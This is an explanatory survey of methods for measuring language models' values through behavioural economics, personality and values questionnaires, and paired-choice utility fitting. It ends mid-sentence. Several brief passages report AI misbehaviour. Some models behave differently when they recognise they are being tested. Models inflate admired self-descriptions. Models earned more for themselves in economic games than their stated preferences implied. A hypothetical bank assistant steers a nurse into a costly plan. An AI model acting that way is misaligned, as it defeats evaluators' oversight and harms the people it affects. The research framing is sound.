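# Measuring the values of AI systems with behavioural economics, psychology and market research, and using the results for social alignment

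## What is being measured, and what social alignment means

Economists, psychologists and market researchers have long inferred what people value from what they say, what they choose and what they will give up for it. Since about 2022, researchers have applied these methods to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and software agents that act on a person's behalf. They give a model a questionnaire, a pair of gambles or a sum of money to divide, and treat the pattern in its answers as evidence about its priorities. The results bear on whether a system does what its operator wants. They also bear on social alignment, which is whether the system's effects on everyone else are acceptable to them.

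The values of language models matter partly because people already delegate economic tasks to them. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point to negotiating, preparing the information used to decide loans, and advising households on saving. People can't specify their wishes for every case a model will meet, so the model's own preferences fill the gaps. Outsiders usually can't look up those preferences, because the leading firms keep their training data and parameters private, but they can observe how the models behave. *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025), a report by Britain's Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), defends behavioural methods on this ground and adds that they are useful whether or not an AI system thinks as people do.

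### How a language model comes to choose

A language model takes in a prompt, meaning all the text that someone puts in front of it, and gives a score to every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. One of Buchanan and Foster's examples offers two annual portfolios. Portfolio A has an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely returns vary) of 10%, portfolio B has 12% with 20%, and the instruction is to reply with A or B only. The choice then comes down to the scores, called logits, on the tokens "A" and "B". A rule called softmax turns logits into probabilities:

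$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

In this formula $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $\tau$ is the temperature, which the researcher can often set. The software draws one token at random with these probabilities. Suppose B's logit is higher than A's by 1 and every other token has negligible probability. The model will answer B 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and 62% at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the software should, in principle, always take the token with the highest logit. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns that answers can still vary from call to call because of rounding in the arithmetic and updates that providers don't announce.

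Economists describe a chooser by giving each option a number, its utility, with higher numbers for options chosen more often. In a random utility model, noise is added to each utility and the chooser picks the option with the highest total. Buchanan and Foster show that softmax is exactly such a model, $U_i = u_i + \tau\varepsilon_i$, where the noise $\varepsilon_i$ follows the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided. Daniel McFadden built the same model for human choices in the early 1970s, but he had to estimate the utilities from what people chose. A researcher can read them directly from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. With a closed model, she has to estimate them by sampling many answers.

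Any logits fit the formula, even ones that reverse when portfolios A and B swap places on the page. The equivalence supplies a scale, but researchers still have to test whether the numbers reflect a stable preference. The one-token reply is also a special case, which Buchanan and Foster compare to fast, associative judgement. If a model writes out its reasoning first, the last logits depend on the reasoning it produced in that run, so measuring how often it chooses B requires repeated complete runs.

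The logits come from training. In pre-training, developers adjust the model's parameters until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts its behaviour towards chosen examples or objectives. Developers may train it on example answers that people wrote, or have people rate its outputs, train a second model to predict the ratings, and train the first to give answers with high predicted ratings (reinforcement learning from human feedback). A tendency to choose the safer portfolio could therefore come from newspaper money columns or from raters who liked cautious advice, and we can't tell which from the choices alone. Developers can also train a model to have this tendency deliberately. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned one open model to preset levels of risk aversion, and its choices then matched the targets closely.

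### Preferences, and what counts as revealing one

In this report, a preference is a stable disposition to choose one option over another. Using the word does not imply that a model has feelings or is conscious. A model's value system is the pattern of priorities that its preferences show across many kinds of outcome, such as money, safety and other people's welfare, so a single choice between portfolios shows only a very small part of it.

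To measure a preference, researchers can ask the model how it feels about financial risk, which gives a stated preference. They can also describe two portfolios and have it pick one, which is a hypothetical choice because nothing happens afterwards. Or they can give it access to an account and have it place the order it picked, which is an enacted choice.

Researchers blur the last two by calling both "revealed preference". In economics, the phrase first referred to preferences inferred from what shoppers actually buy. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) uses "stated" for the general principle that a model favours when the question has no context, and "revealed" for its choice in a specific described scenario. Buchanan and Foster also call the model's single-token answer a revealed preference, although no money is invested. Both are hypothetical choices. Other researchers reserve the phrase for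 choices of tasks that the model must then carry out, so readers should check whether the model had to act on its choice.

Measuring a model's answers and measuring its actions can give different results. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers to elicitation questions, used them to predict outcomes in economic games, and compared the predictions with actual play. In every game, every model earned more for itself than its answers implied. The gap was widest for the Muse and Qwen models in a public goods game, in which players decide how much to pay into a shared pot. Their answers implied a fairly balanced split, but in play they did well while their partners did badly. Making a move in a game is still different from placing an order on a real account.

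### Predicting people, measuring a model, testing obedience

Very similar experiments can serve three different research aims. Suppose a model has to choose between two savings plans. Plan A pays a guaranteed 3% a year, while Plan B pays 6% on average but can lose 15% in a bad year.

A researcher who wants to predict what people would choose can ask a model, "A 58-year-old nurse has £40,000 and retires in seven years. Which plan does she take?" The answer is right if it matches what such nurses do, which the researcher can check only against data from nurses. If seven in ten of them take plan A, a good simulation returns A in about seven draws out of ten. A model that returns A every time predicts the majority's choice but misses the three in ten nurses who choose differently.

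To measure the model's own default, she removes the nurse from the prompt and writes, "Choose plan A or plan B." The question no longer has a correct answer. If the model chooses A 95% of the time across many wordings, the model itself has a cautious default.

A test of whether the model follows its principal, the person or firm it acts for, needs a mandate in the prompt: "Your client wants the highest long-run return and accepts bad years. Choose." Plan B is then correct because it is what the client asked for, however prudent Plan A looks. If the model chooses B, we learn that the instruction worked, but not which plan the model would choose by default.

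In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) use language models as cheap stand-ins for human subjects. They call such a model *Homo silicus*, by analogy with *Homo economicus*, the rational agent of economic theory. In one simulation they gave GPT-4 political identities from socialist to libertarian and asked whether a shop acts fairly when it raises the price of snow shovels after a storm. The "socialist" agents objected and the "libertarian" ones were far more tolerant. Because the identities were assigned, these answers are not evidence of GPT-4's own politics. They also ran a version of the dictator game, where one player decides how to divide money with another. Models told to care about equity made equitable choices. When they removed the instructions, the experiment measured the models' defaults instead, and some models maximised the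 total payoff while others tended towards selfishness.

The most common mistake is probably to treat a model's default behaviour as a forecast of human behaviour. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that models were consistent and outcome-driven on psychological decision tasks, which made them poor replicas of the people who take the same tasks. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) argues that even matching choices are weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because the models it tested lacked the instability that people show in their sensitivity to price. Lin therefore asks for different evidence depending on whether the model serves as a research tool, an evaluation target, a simulator of people or a model of human cognition. That list has no separate category for obedience to a principal, though some work aims for it. For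 example, *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) tries to fit a model's output to one individual's tolerance for risk.

### A thousand answers are not a thousand respondents

Suppose the researcher puts the plain savings question to one model 1,000 times and gets plan A 700 times. Analysed like a survey, the result would be 70%, plus or minus 3 points. That interval is fine for the probability that this model returns A to this wording at this temperature, but it has no bearing on savers. The exercise is closer to asking one person with no memory the same question 1,000 times than to surveying 1,000 people. All the answers come from the same parameters and training history, and *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that counting them as separate participants inflates the sample and makes the results look more certain than they are.

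Varying the question helps less than one might hope. Let her write 50 savings scenarios and draw 20 answers to each. Survey statisticians correct for clustered answers with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to this problem:

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(\bar{n} - 1)$$

Here $\bar{n}$ is the number of answers per scenario and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers to the same scenario. With $\rho = 0.5$ the design effect is 10.5, so 1,000 answers carry as much information as about 95 independent ones, and the 3 points become 9. If the model always answers a given scenario the same way, $\rho$ is 1 and the 1,000 answers carry only as much information as 50 independent ones. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) therefore counts a prompt, its paraphrases and every answer to them as one unit.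 Counting individual answers would have made one of its samples look more than a hundred times larger.

The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. For a claim about one model and one wording, the unit can be the individual draw. For a claim about that model's attitude to savings risk, the unit is the scenario, and the researcher should average the draws within each scenario before computing any standard error. For a claim about language models in general, the unit is the model, and there are never many models to test. According to *GYROval*, standard methods need about 50 clusters, and with panels of 11 to 20 models, a test meant to have a 5% false-positive rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. In a simulated hiring experiment, Horton and colleagues queried 43 models and clustered their standard errors by model, which is about the best anyone can do. Even then, the models are not fully independent.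 *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) raises this problem both for different models and for different characters that one model plays.

The spread of the answers also needs careful interpretation, because it depends partly on the temperature the researcher chooses. When *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) reran 14 psychology studies on language models, low temperatures produced almost no variation in the answers and exaggerated the effect sizes. The usual measure of effect size divides the difference between groups by the spread, so a trivial difference can look huge when the spread is near zero.

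### Direct and social alignment

A bank puts a savings assistant on its website and tells it to move customers into plan B, which earns the bank a higher fee. The assistant does so politely and without error. The nurse with £40,000 takes plan B, and a bad year just before she retires costs her £6,000.

The assistant is directly aligned because it pursues the goals of its operator, the bank. It fails at social alignment, which requires its effects to be acceptable to the wider group it affects, including the nurse. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) draws this distinction. The assistant would get a perfect score on a test of obedience to the bank, so finding the failure also requires learning what the customers want and deciding how to weigh that against the bank's interest. Welfare economics has formal tools for this weighing.

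Korinek and Balwit emphasize externalities, costs that fall on people who had no part in the decision. These can arise even when every assistant serves its own saver faithfully. Buchanan and Foster, citing work by Imas, Lee and Misra, argue that when many delegated choices are made in one market, the models' attitude to risk begins to affect how that market allocates resources. Better engineering can fix an assistant that misreads its operator, but not a conflict between the operator and everyone else. Korinek and Balwit look to governance to address such conflicts, by enforcing existing norms on developers and operators and writing new ones that apply directly to AI systems.

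### From GPT-3 to "AI behavioral science"

Social scientists have experimented with artificial agents almost since the first programmable computers, as *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025) recounts. Language models themselves became experimental subjects with work such as Binz and Schulz's *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022), which gave OpenAI's GPT-3 twelve classic problems from psychology. GPT-3 solved six, and its other six answers were mistakes that people commonly make. Small changes to the problems led to wrong answers. In a well-known logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over, listing the cards in a different order turned a right answer into a wrong one. Told that 15% of a city's cabs were blue and 85% green, GPT-3 put the chance that a cab in an accident was black at 20%, although none of the cabs were black.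 Binz and Schulz suspected that the original problems were in GPT-3's training text.

Horton's first draft followed in 2023 and also used GPT-3, but to study people rather than the model itself. GPT-3 is long obsolete, and the paper's 2026 revision uses dozens of newer models. The order of options can still affect newer models' answers. Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models in 2026 and found that their rankings of assets were almost always consistent, but moving an option to another place in the menu could change the value a model attached to it.

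By 2025 there was enough of this work, in enough disciplines, that people began to organise it. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) proposed studying AI agents by observing and experimenting on what they do in context. A workshop at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences that spring led to a broader agenda, *AI Behavioral Science* (2026). It covers using the tools of social science to assess AI behaviour, using AI to study people, and studying what happens when people and AI systems interact. Its central idea for assessment is the "as-if" objective, which is the goal that would best explain a system's choices if the system were pursuing one. This objective summarises behaviour in the situations sampled, without assuming that the goal exists inside the system, and is useful only if it predicts behaviour in other situations.

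The agenda describes several obstacles to measurement. Answers can vary between draws and with the wording of a question, so it recommends that researchers report the number of draws, the temperature, the whole distribution of answers and how far the result moves under paraphrase. A provider can alter or withdraw a model between two tests, so any finding about a closed system applies only to the time of the test. One system may also have several behavioural profiles, in which case the objective a researcher recovers belongs to only one of them. Some models may behave differently when they recognise that they are probably being tested (evaluation awareness). A model trained on much of the behavioural science literature may already have learned the classic instruments and the answers researchers expect.

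## Asking a model about its values with psychological questionnaires

Psychologists usually measure people's values and personality by having them rate short statements about themselves. The statements are text and the answers are numbers, so a researcher can give the same questionnaire to a language model in a few minutes. The model's answers are stated preferences, and their meaning depends on assumptions that psychologists checked on people when they designed the questionnaire.

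### How answers become a score

Research on models' values most often uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, according to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025). Schwartz defines values as goals that guide people's lives across situations. His ten values are power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism (concern for everyone's welfare), benevolence (concern for the people one is close to), tradition, conformity and security. He arranges them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones, such as benevolence and power, on opposite sides.

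His Portrait Values Questionnaire consists of one-sentence portraits of a person, such as "It is important to him/her to have a good time", and respondents rate how much the person resembles them. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) describes the revised version, which has 57 portraits, three for each of 19 finer-grained values. *AI and My Values* (2026) scored it by averaging the three ratings for each value and subtracting the respondent's average over all 57. Without the subtraction, a respondent who rates everything highly would appear to hold every value strongly. A model whose benevolence ratings average 5.2 and whose 57 ratings average 4.6 would score +0.6 on benevolence.

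Personality questionnaires mostly cover the Big Five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and distress). Many include reversed items, on which agreement counts against the trait. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is an ordinary item and "I keep my cool" is a reversed one. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the researcher replaces an answer $x$ to a reversed item with $6-x$, then averages the answers to all the items for that trait.

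### Putting the questions to a model

A prompt for one item usually combines an instruction, the statement and the answer scale, and asks for a single number. The researcher can start a new conversation for each item, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones, or present many items together, as people see them. She then reads the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "5", or samples repeatedly and averages the answers. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, put each of 300 items to every model 30 times at temperature 1. For the seven models whose token probabilities were available, these averages had a correlation of .999 with the scores implied by the probabilities, so 30 samples are plenty for one wording of an item.

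A researcher has to paraphrase the items, shuffle the answer options and include reversed items to find out whether the wording produced the answer. Shuffling reveals a preference for the letter A or for whichever option comes first, and reversed items reveal a tendency to agree with any statement. *STONIC* (2026), a framework for profiling models' values, treats the prompt format and the scoring method as part of what is measured, which seems right because both can change the result so much.

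### What reliability and validity require

A test is reliable if its measurements are consistent, and valid if it measures what its designers intended. The usual index of consistency between items is Cronbach's alpha. For $k$ standardised items whose average correlation with one another is $\bar{r}$, it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar{r}}{1+(k-1)\bar{r}}$$

Ten items with an average correlation of 0.61 give an alpha of 0.94, above the minimum of 0.7 that psychologists usually accept. These correlations are across respondents. For example, people who agree that they worry also tend to agree that they get upset easily. A single model at its default settings is only one respondent, so there are no such correlations to calculate. Researchers work around this either by treating many models as the respondents or by giving one model many characters to play. Much of the disagreement about questionnaires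 comes from this difference in design.

Validity needs evidence from outside the test. Convergent validity means that scores correlate with scores on another test of the same trait. Discriminant validity means that they correlate much less with scores on tests of other traits. Criterion validity means that scores relate to outcomes the trait should predict. For example, low agreeableness scores should be associated with aggression. Psychologists have this evidence for people but have to collect it again for models, because an item may relate to the trait differently in a new population, or not at all.

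### When a model agrees with a statement and its reverse

Take a two-item extraversion test with "I am talkative" and the reversed item "I am quiet". Four imaginary models answer it:

| Model | "Talkative" | "Quiet" | "Quiet" after reversal | Extraversion score | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Q | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| R | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| S | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

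Model P agrees both that it is talkative and that it is quiet, model Q is neutral about both statements, and model R disagrees with both. All three score 3, so anyone who sees only the scores will conclude that they are moderately extraverted.

The last column comes from a formula that Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, use to separate the trait from the bias. Let $\bar{R}_f$ be the average raw answer to ordinary items, $\bar{R}_r$ the average raw answer to reversed ones, and $m$ the midpoint of the scale:

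$$\hat\theta = m + \tfrac12(\bar{R}_f - \bar{R}_r), \qquad \hat b = \tfrac12(\bar{R}_f + \bar{R}_r) - m$$

The trait estimate $\hat\theta$ depends on the difference between the two averages, and the bias estimate $\hat b$ depends on their sum. The bias cancels out of the score only on a balanced test. With three ordinary items and one reversed, model P would score 3.5 and look like an extravert, while with one ordinary item and three reversed it would score 2.5 and look like an introvert.

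Real models have behaved like model P. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) measured agreement bias as the average score on ordinary items minus the average score on reversed items, after flipping the reversed items' scores. This difference equals $2\hat b$. It averaged close to zero across more than a million people, but was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

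Agreement bias can also produce a high alpha. Suppose ten models answer a test that has no reversed items, and each model gives the same number for every item, though the number differs between models. Models that always answer 5 score high on every item and those that always answer 2 score low, so the items correlate perfectly and alpha is 1. The test appears perfectly reliable even though no model's answers depended on the questions.

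### The best case for questionnaires

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at Google DeepMind and Cambridge, is the most thorough attempt to validate a personality test on models. The researchers gave 18 models a 300-item Big Five inventory (the IPIP-NEO), a separate 44-item one, and 11 questionnaires on related matters such as aggression, creativity and values. They presented each item with every combination of 50 short biographies, five instructions and five answer formats, which makes 1,250 simulated respondents and 523,750 answers per model. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the peer-reviewed version in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*.

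Large models fine-tuned to follow instructions did well. For GPT-4o and Google's Flan-PaLM 540B, scores for the same trait on the two inventories correlated at 0.90 on average. These correlations exceeded those between different traits by 0.48 and 0.51, above the study's threshold of 0.40 for discriminant validity. Models without such fine-tuning failed. For the base Llama 2 70B, the average correlation between scores for the same trait was 0.00, compared with 0.82 for its chat version. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that the test was both reliable and valid for 8 of the 18 models.

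Serapio-García and colleagues also prompted models to show a trait at one of nine levels, using adjectives such as "silent" and "talkative". In 11 of 12 models the scores followed the requested levels closely. The prompted traits also showed up in the social media posts the models wrote.

These are good results, but most of them measure how well the model plays an assigned character. The 1,250 respondents differed because the prompts told the model to answer as different people, for instance someone who loves mushroom ravioli and works in an animal shelter. A high correlation between two inventories therefore means that the model portrayed each person consistently. We learn little from this about the model's own defaults, and the same was true when Horton and colleagues assigned political identities to GPT-4. The criterion tests were similarly limited, since most of the "outcomes" were answers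 to other questionnaires.

### Admired answers and favourite letters

People tend to describe themselves as better than they are, which psychologists call social-desirability bias. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) found the same tendency in models by changing only the number of items in a prompt. The researchers gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of 1 to 20 items, starting a new conversation for each batch. GPT-4's conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 with single items to 4.20 with 20 at once, and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The five traits shifted by an average of 1.20 standard deviations of the human population, enough to move an average person to about the 88th percentile.

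Salecha and colleagues attribute the shift to the model recognising the test. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a set of five items as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time. A larger batch also lets the model match its answers to one another, which could itself change them. But telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five test moved its answers even when it saw only one item, which supports the researchers' explanation. Reversing every item cut the shift by about half, so agreement bias can't account for all of it.

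A bias towards admired answers is hard to remove from a value questionnaire. Subtracting a model's overall average corrects for high ratings across the board, but this bias would raise benevolence scores and lower power scores, so the subtraction would not remove it. According to *Large Language Model Psychometrics*, studies with Schwartz's instruments typically find that models score high on universalism, benevolence, conformity and security and are opposed to power and achievement. This profile could come from prosocial priorities or from a tendency to give whatever answer people admire.

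Some answers depend more on the layout of the options than on their content. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4. All the models had a substantial bias involving the letter A, and it was strongest in the smaller ones. When the researchers averaged over shuffled options, models without instruction tuning gave nearly equal weight to every answer. Tuned models varied more from question to question, but their answers were still closer to an even split than to the American population's. GPT-4 matched people most closely, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

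A language model has no sex and no health insurance, so an even split on such questions is arguably the correct answer. The opinion poll results were more damaging, because models' answers appeared closest to those of whichever groups were most evenly divided. Earlier work by Santurkar, Durmus and others had found untuned models closest to lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that these groups' answers were the nearest to random in their respective categories of income, politics and religion.

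### Results on models of 2025 and 2026

Most of the models in those studies are now obsolete, and the problems are smaller in newer models but remain. Meyer and colleagues gave the IPIP-NEO and 24 measures of risk-taking to 56 models, including GPT-5.4 and a version of Claude Opus, at temperature 0 and without asking them to play characters. If respondents differ mainly in a trait, their raw answers to ordinary and reversed items should correlate negatively. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among the models, and the other four traits showed the same contrast. They calculate that response bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% between people.

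A test's reliability depended on its share of reversed items. Across 29 tests, that share correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items. Cronbach's alpha was 0.85 to 0.96 on tests with few or no reversed items, and zero or below on tests balanced between regular and reversed items.

It is less clear how far this applies to the best current models, because 46 of the 56 were open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The ten proprietary models had about half as much bias on average, and on agreeableness and conscientiousness their typical bias was no larger than a typical person's. The 81–90% is also a share of the differences between models. If every developer trained its models to be equally calm and agreeable, those traits would hardly vary and bias would account for most of the differences, even though each model had a real disposition. But Meyer and colleagues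 found that most models scored near the midpoint of every trait, and uniformly calm and agreeable models wouldn't score that way.

### Can we assume a human factor structure?

We can't assume that a model's score on a psychological questionnaire means the same thing as a person's. Factor analysis finds groups of items whose answers rise and fall together across respondents. In human data, Big Five items form five such groups, which justifies adding up the answers in each group. A test has measurement invariance between two populations if it relates to the underlying trait in the same way in both. Without it, a model's 4.2 on agreeableness is not comparable with a person's 4.2.

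When Sühr and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 answer as 100 different characters, none of the models reproduced the five groups, even though GPT-4's alpha was at least 0.90, higher than the 0.87 for humans. Newer models haven't reproduced the human structure either. Contreras wrote his 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. The answers of 25 models formed five stable groups, which he named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity, and none of them reliably matched a Big Five trait. Writing items for models only partly solves the problem, though. When he measured the same tendencies with short scenarios, the models' ranking was unrelated to their ranking on the questionnaire, and their self-descriptions barely correlated with people's ratings of their behaviour.

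Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single dimension explained 47.1% of the variance in scores. Tests of empathy, mindfulness and the need for certainty all correlated above 0.9 with this dimension, so for models they largely measure the same thing. Models at one end more readily endorsed statements about feelings and bodily experience, while models at the other end favoured socially desirable statements. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42, far from GPT-5.4-Pro, which had the lowest score at −10.34; the highest was 8.05. Developers may have trained some models not to claim an inner life, so a low empathy score could reflect that training rather than how the model treats a distressed user.

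Results for particular instruments are more mixed. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which treated 37 models as survey respondents, found the human structure intact for questions about work performance. But in the average model, two-thirds of the testable pairs of subscales were too closely related to count as separate traits. For Schwartz's values, *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024) got a more human-like pattern by telling the model which value mattered most to it, after which the model rated neighbouring values on the circle highly and distant ones low. Even a good match with the human pattern would be weak evidence of a disposition, because *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* recovered the dimensions from numerical representations of the items' wording, without anyone answering them.

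### Screening and comparing versions

A questionnaire can still be useful without any claim that the model has human traits. *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence* recommends using questionnaires to describe a model's response patterns under stated conditions and to compare models. Giving a model a 44-item inventory 20 times takes 880 one-number answers, few enough that a developer can repeat the test after every update.

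*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* includes a comparison of personality questionnaire scores for GPT-4o and GPT-5, with 20 runs per model. Openness hardly changed (4.68 to 4.69), but conscientiousness rose from 4.12 to 4.69. That rise is about seven times the standard error from repeated runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance variation between runs. But GPT-5 could be more inclined to give admired answers, or could react differently to the wording. A developer who sees such a rise has reason to test whether the new version checks its work more carefully, rather than assume that it does.

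For a meaningful comparison between two versions of a model, the developer should use the same prompts, batch size and answer format for both, and report ordinary and reversed items separately. If both averages rise, the response bias has changed, whereas a trait change moves them in opposite directions. Many existing tests have too few reversed items for this check, and good ones take work to write. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale on half the items instead, but nobody has yet tested whether that separates trait from bias.

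## Estimating what a model values from choices between pairs

A model that must choose between two outcomes can't score both highly, as it could on a rating scale, and a habit of agreeing with statements doesn't favour either outcome. Psychologists have used such paired comparisons since the 1920s. With enough of them, a researcher can estimate a utility for each outcome and put very different outcomes, such as a scientific discovery and a gift of $5,000, on one scale.

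In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used choices between pairs to estimate how much large language models value hundreds of outcomes. They concluded that the models have coherent value systems and that some of their values are shocking. Much of the later work either copies their procedure or disputes their interpretation.

### From choices to utilities

The researcher first writes the outcomes as short sentences. Mazeika and colleagues used 500, including "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation". The researcher then puts two of them into a prompt as options A and B. *Utility Engineering* presents the options as observations about the state of the world and asks the model which implied state it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply. Because many models tend to choose one letter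 more often, the researcher asks every question with the options in both orders. Mazeika's team sampled ten answers in each order and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

Comparing every pair of 500 outcomes would take about 2.5 million answers, at 20 for each of the 124,750 pairs. The team used 8,965 pairs, or about 7%. They began with random pairs and fitted provisional utilities, then concentrated on pairs of outcomes that had similar utilities and had appeared in few comparisons so far. Pairs with similar utilities are more informative because the model's choice is harder to predict.

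The simplest way to turn the answers into utilities is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)}}$$

Here $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the utilities of the two outcomes. The formula is the softmax rule with two options and a temperature of 1, so outcomes with equal utilities each win half the time. If $w_{ij}$ is the number of times outcome $i$ beat outcome $j$, the fitting program looks for the utilities that make the observed answers most probable, which means maximising

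$$\ell = \sum_{i<j}\left[w_{ij}\ln P(i \text{ over } j) + w_{ji}\ln P(j \text{ over } i)\right]$$

The predicted choices depend only on the differences between utilities, so adding 5 to every utility changes none of the predictions. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and a utility of −0.5 doesn't mean that the model would rather avoid the outcome.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed an older version with normally distributed noise. Each outcome has a mean utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and

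$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. *Utility Engineering* uses this version, so its 500 outcomes need 1,000 parameters. The separate variances allow for outcomes that a model ranks erratically, perhaps because the description is vague.

### Testing the utilities on pairs left out of the fit

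A fitting program will return utilities for any set of answers, including random ones. The researcher therefore holds out some pairs, fits the utilities to the model's choices on the rest, and checks whether those utilities predict its choices on the held-out pairs.

Suppose a model picks the discovery of a new particle (A) over $5,000 (B) in 88% of trials, and $5,000 over a coffee mug (C) in 73%. Rearranging the Bradley-Terry formula gives the utility gap as $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of trials that the better outcome won:

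$$u_A-u_B = \ln\frac{0.88}{0.12} \approx 1.99, \qquad u_B-u_C = \ln\frac{0.73}{0.27} \approx 0.99$$

The gap between A and C should then be about 2.99, so A should beat C in about 95% of trials. Thurstone's version with equal variances predicts 96%, and the two models' predictions rarely differ by much more than this.

Now suppose the model picks the particle over the mug in only 60% of trials. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap, since with 100 trials for each of the first two pairs it puts the prediction between about 90% and 98%. The noise in the model's choices might follow a different distribution from the one the formula assumes. A more serious possibility is that how much the model values an outcome depends on the alternative. For instance, it might compare two gifts by price but compare a gift with a discovery by some other standard. No single number per outcome could then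 describe its choices. If the model picked the mug over the particle in more than half of trials, its preferences across the three pairs would form a cycle, which no set of utilities can reproduce.

Researchers usually report held-out accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the outcome with the higher utility is also the one the model chose more often. This score is lenient. The 60% result would count as a success because the particle still won, whereas cross-entropy would reflect the error because it penalises wrong probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues plotted cross-entropy in their first preprint and accuracy in the version they published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Accuracy also depends on the list of outcomes. A list with asteroid strikes and kayaks contains many easy pairs, so 90% on that list is less impressive than 90% on a list of similar gifts.

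### What *Utility Engineering* found

The main experiment covered 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models, from very small ones to GPT-4o. Mazeika and colleagues measured capability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Held-out accuracy rose with MMLU score (correlation 0.76). GPT-4o had a held-out accuracy of 92.0%, and on an average pair it chose the same outcome in 90.3% of its answers.

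As a control, the team fitted utilities to coin flips in place of a model's answers. Accuracy was 50.3%, so the fitting procedure can't create coherence by itself. On average, 58.7% of the flips for each pair went to the more frequent outcome, which is above half only because 20 flips rarely split evenly.

More capable models also had more similar utilities, which the team attributes to overlapping pre-training data. The team also looked for utilities inside the models by training linear probes, simple formulas that predict an outcome's utility from the model's internal activity as it processes the description. The probes were close to chance on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, but on one with 70 billion they predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. A probe works from one outcome at a time, so large models seem to represent something like a rating of each outcome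 before they compare any. But the probes can't show whether this is just a rating of how good most people would consider the outcome.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fit with Thurstone's model. It showed each pair in both orders, asked a median of about 9,100 questions for each combination of model and topic, and held out 5% of the pairs. It also added a check that needs no theory of value, namely that saving more people of the same religion or country, or more animals of the same species, should have a higher utility. The rank correlation between the number saved and the fitted utility averaged 0.9998, and the lowest average for any combination of model and topic was 0.9979. The procedure clearly recovers this expected ordering, but comparisons between different groups are much harder to check.

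### How utilities become an exchange rate

The most widely quoted results in *Utility Engineering* are exchange rates, such as the number of American lives that a model treats as equal to one Japanese life. To derive one, the researcher writes outcomes with different quantities of each good, for example 1, 10 or 100 people saved from each country. She estimates their utilities as before and then fits a curve for each good $X$:

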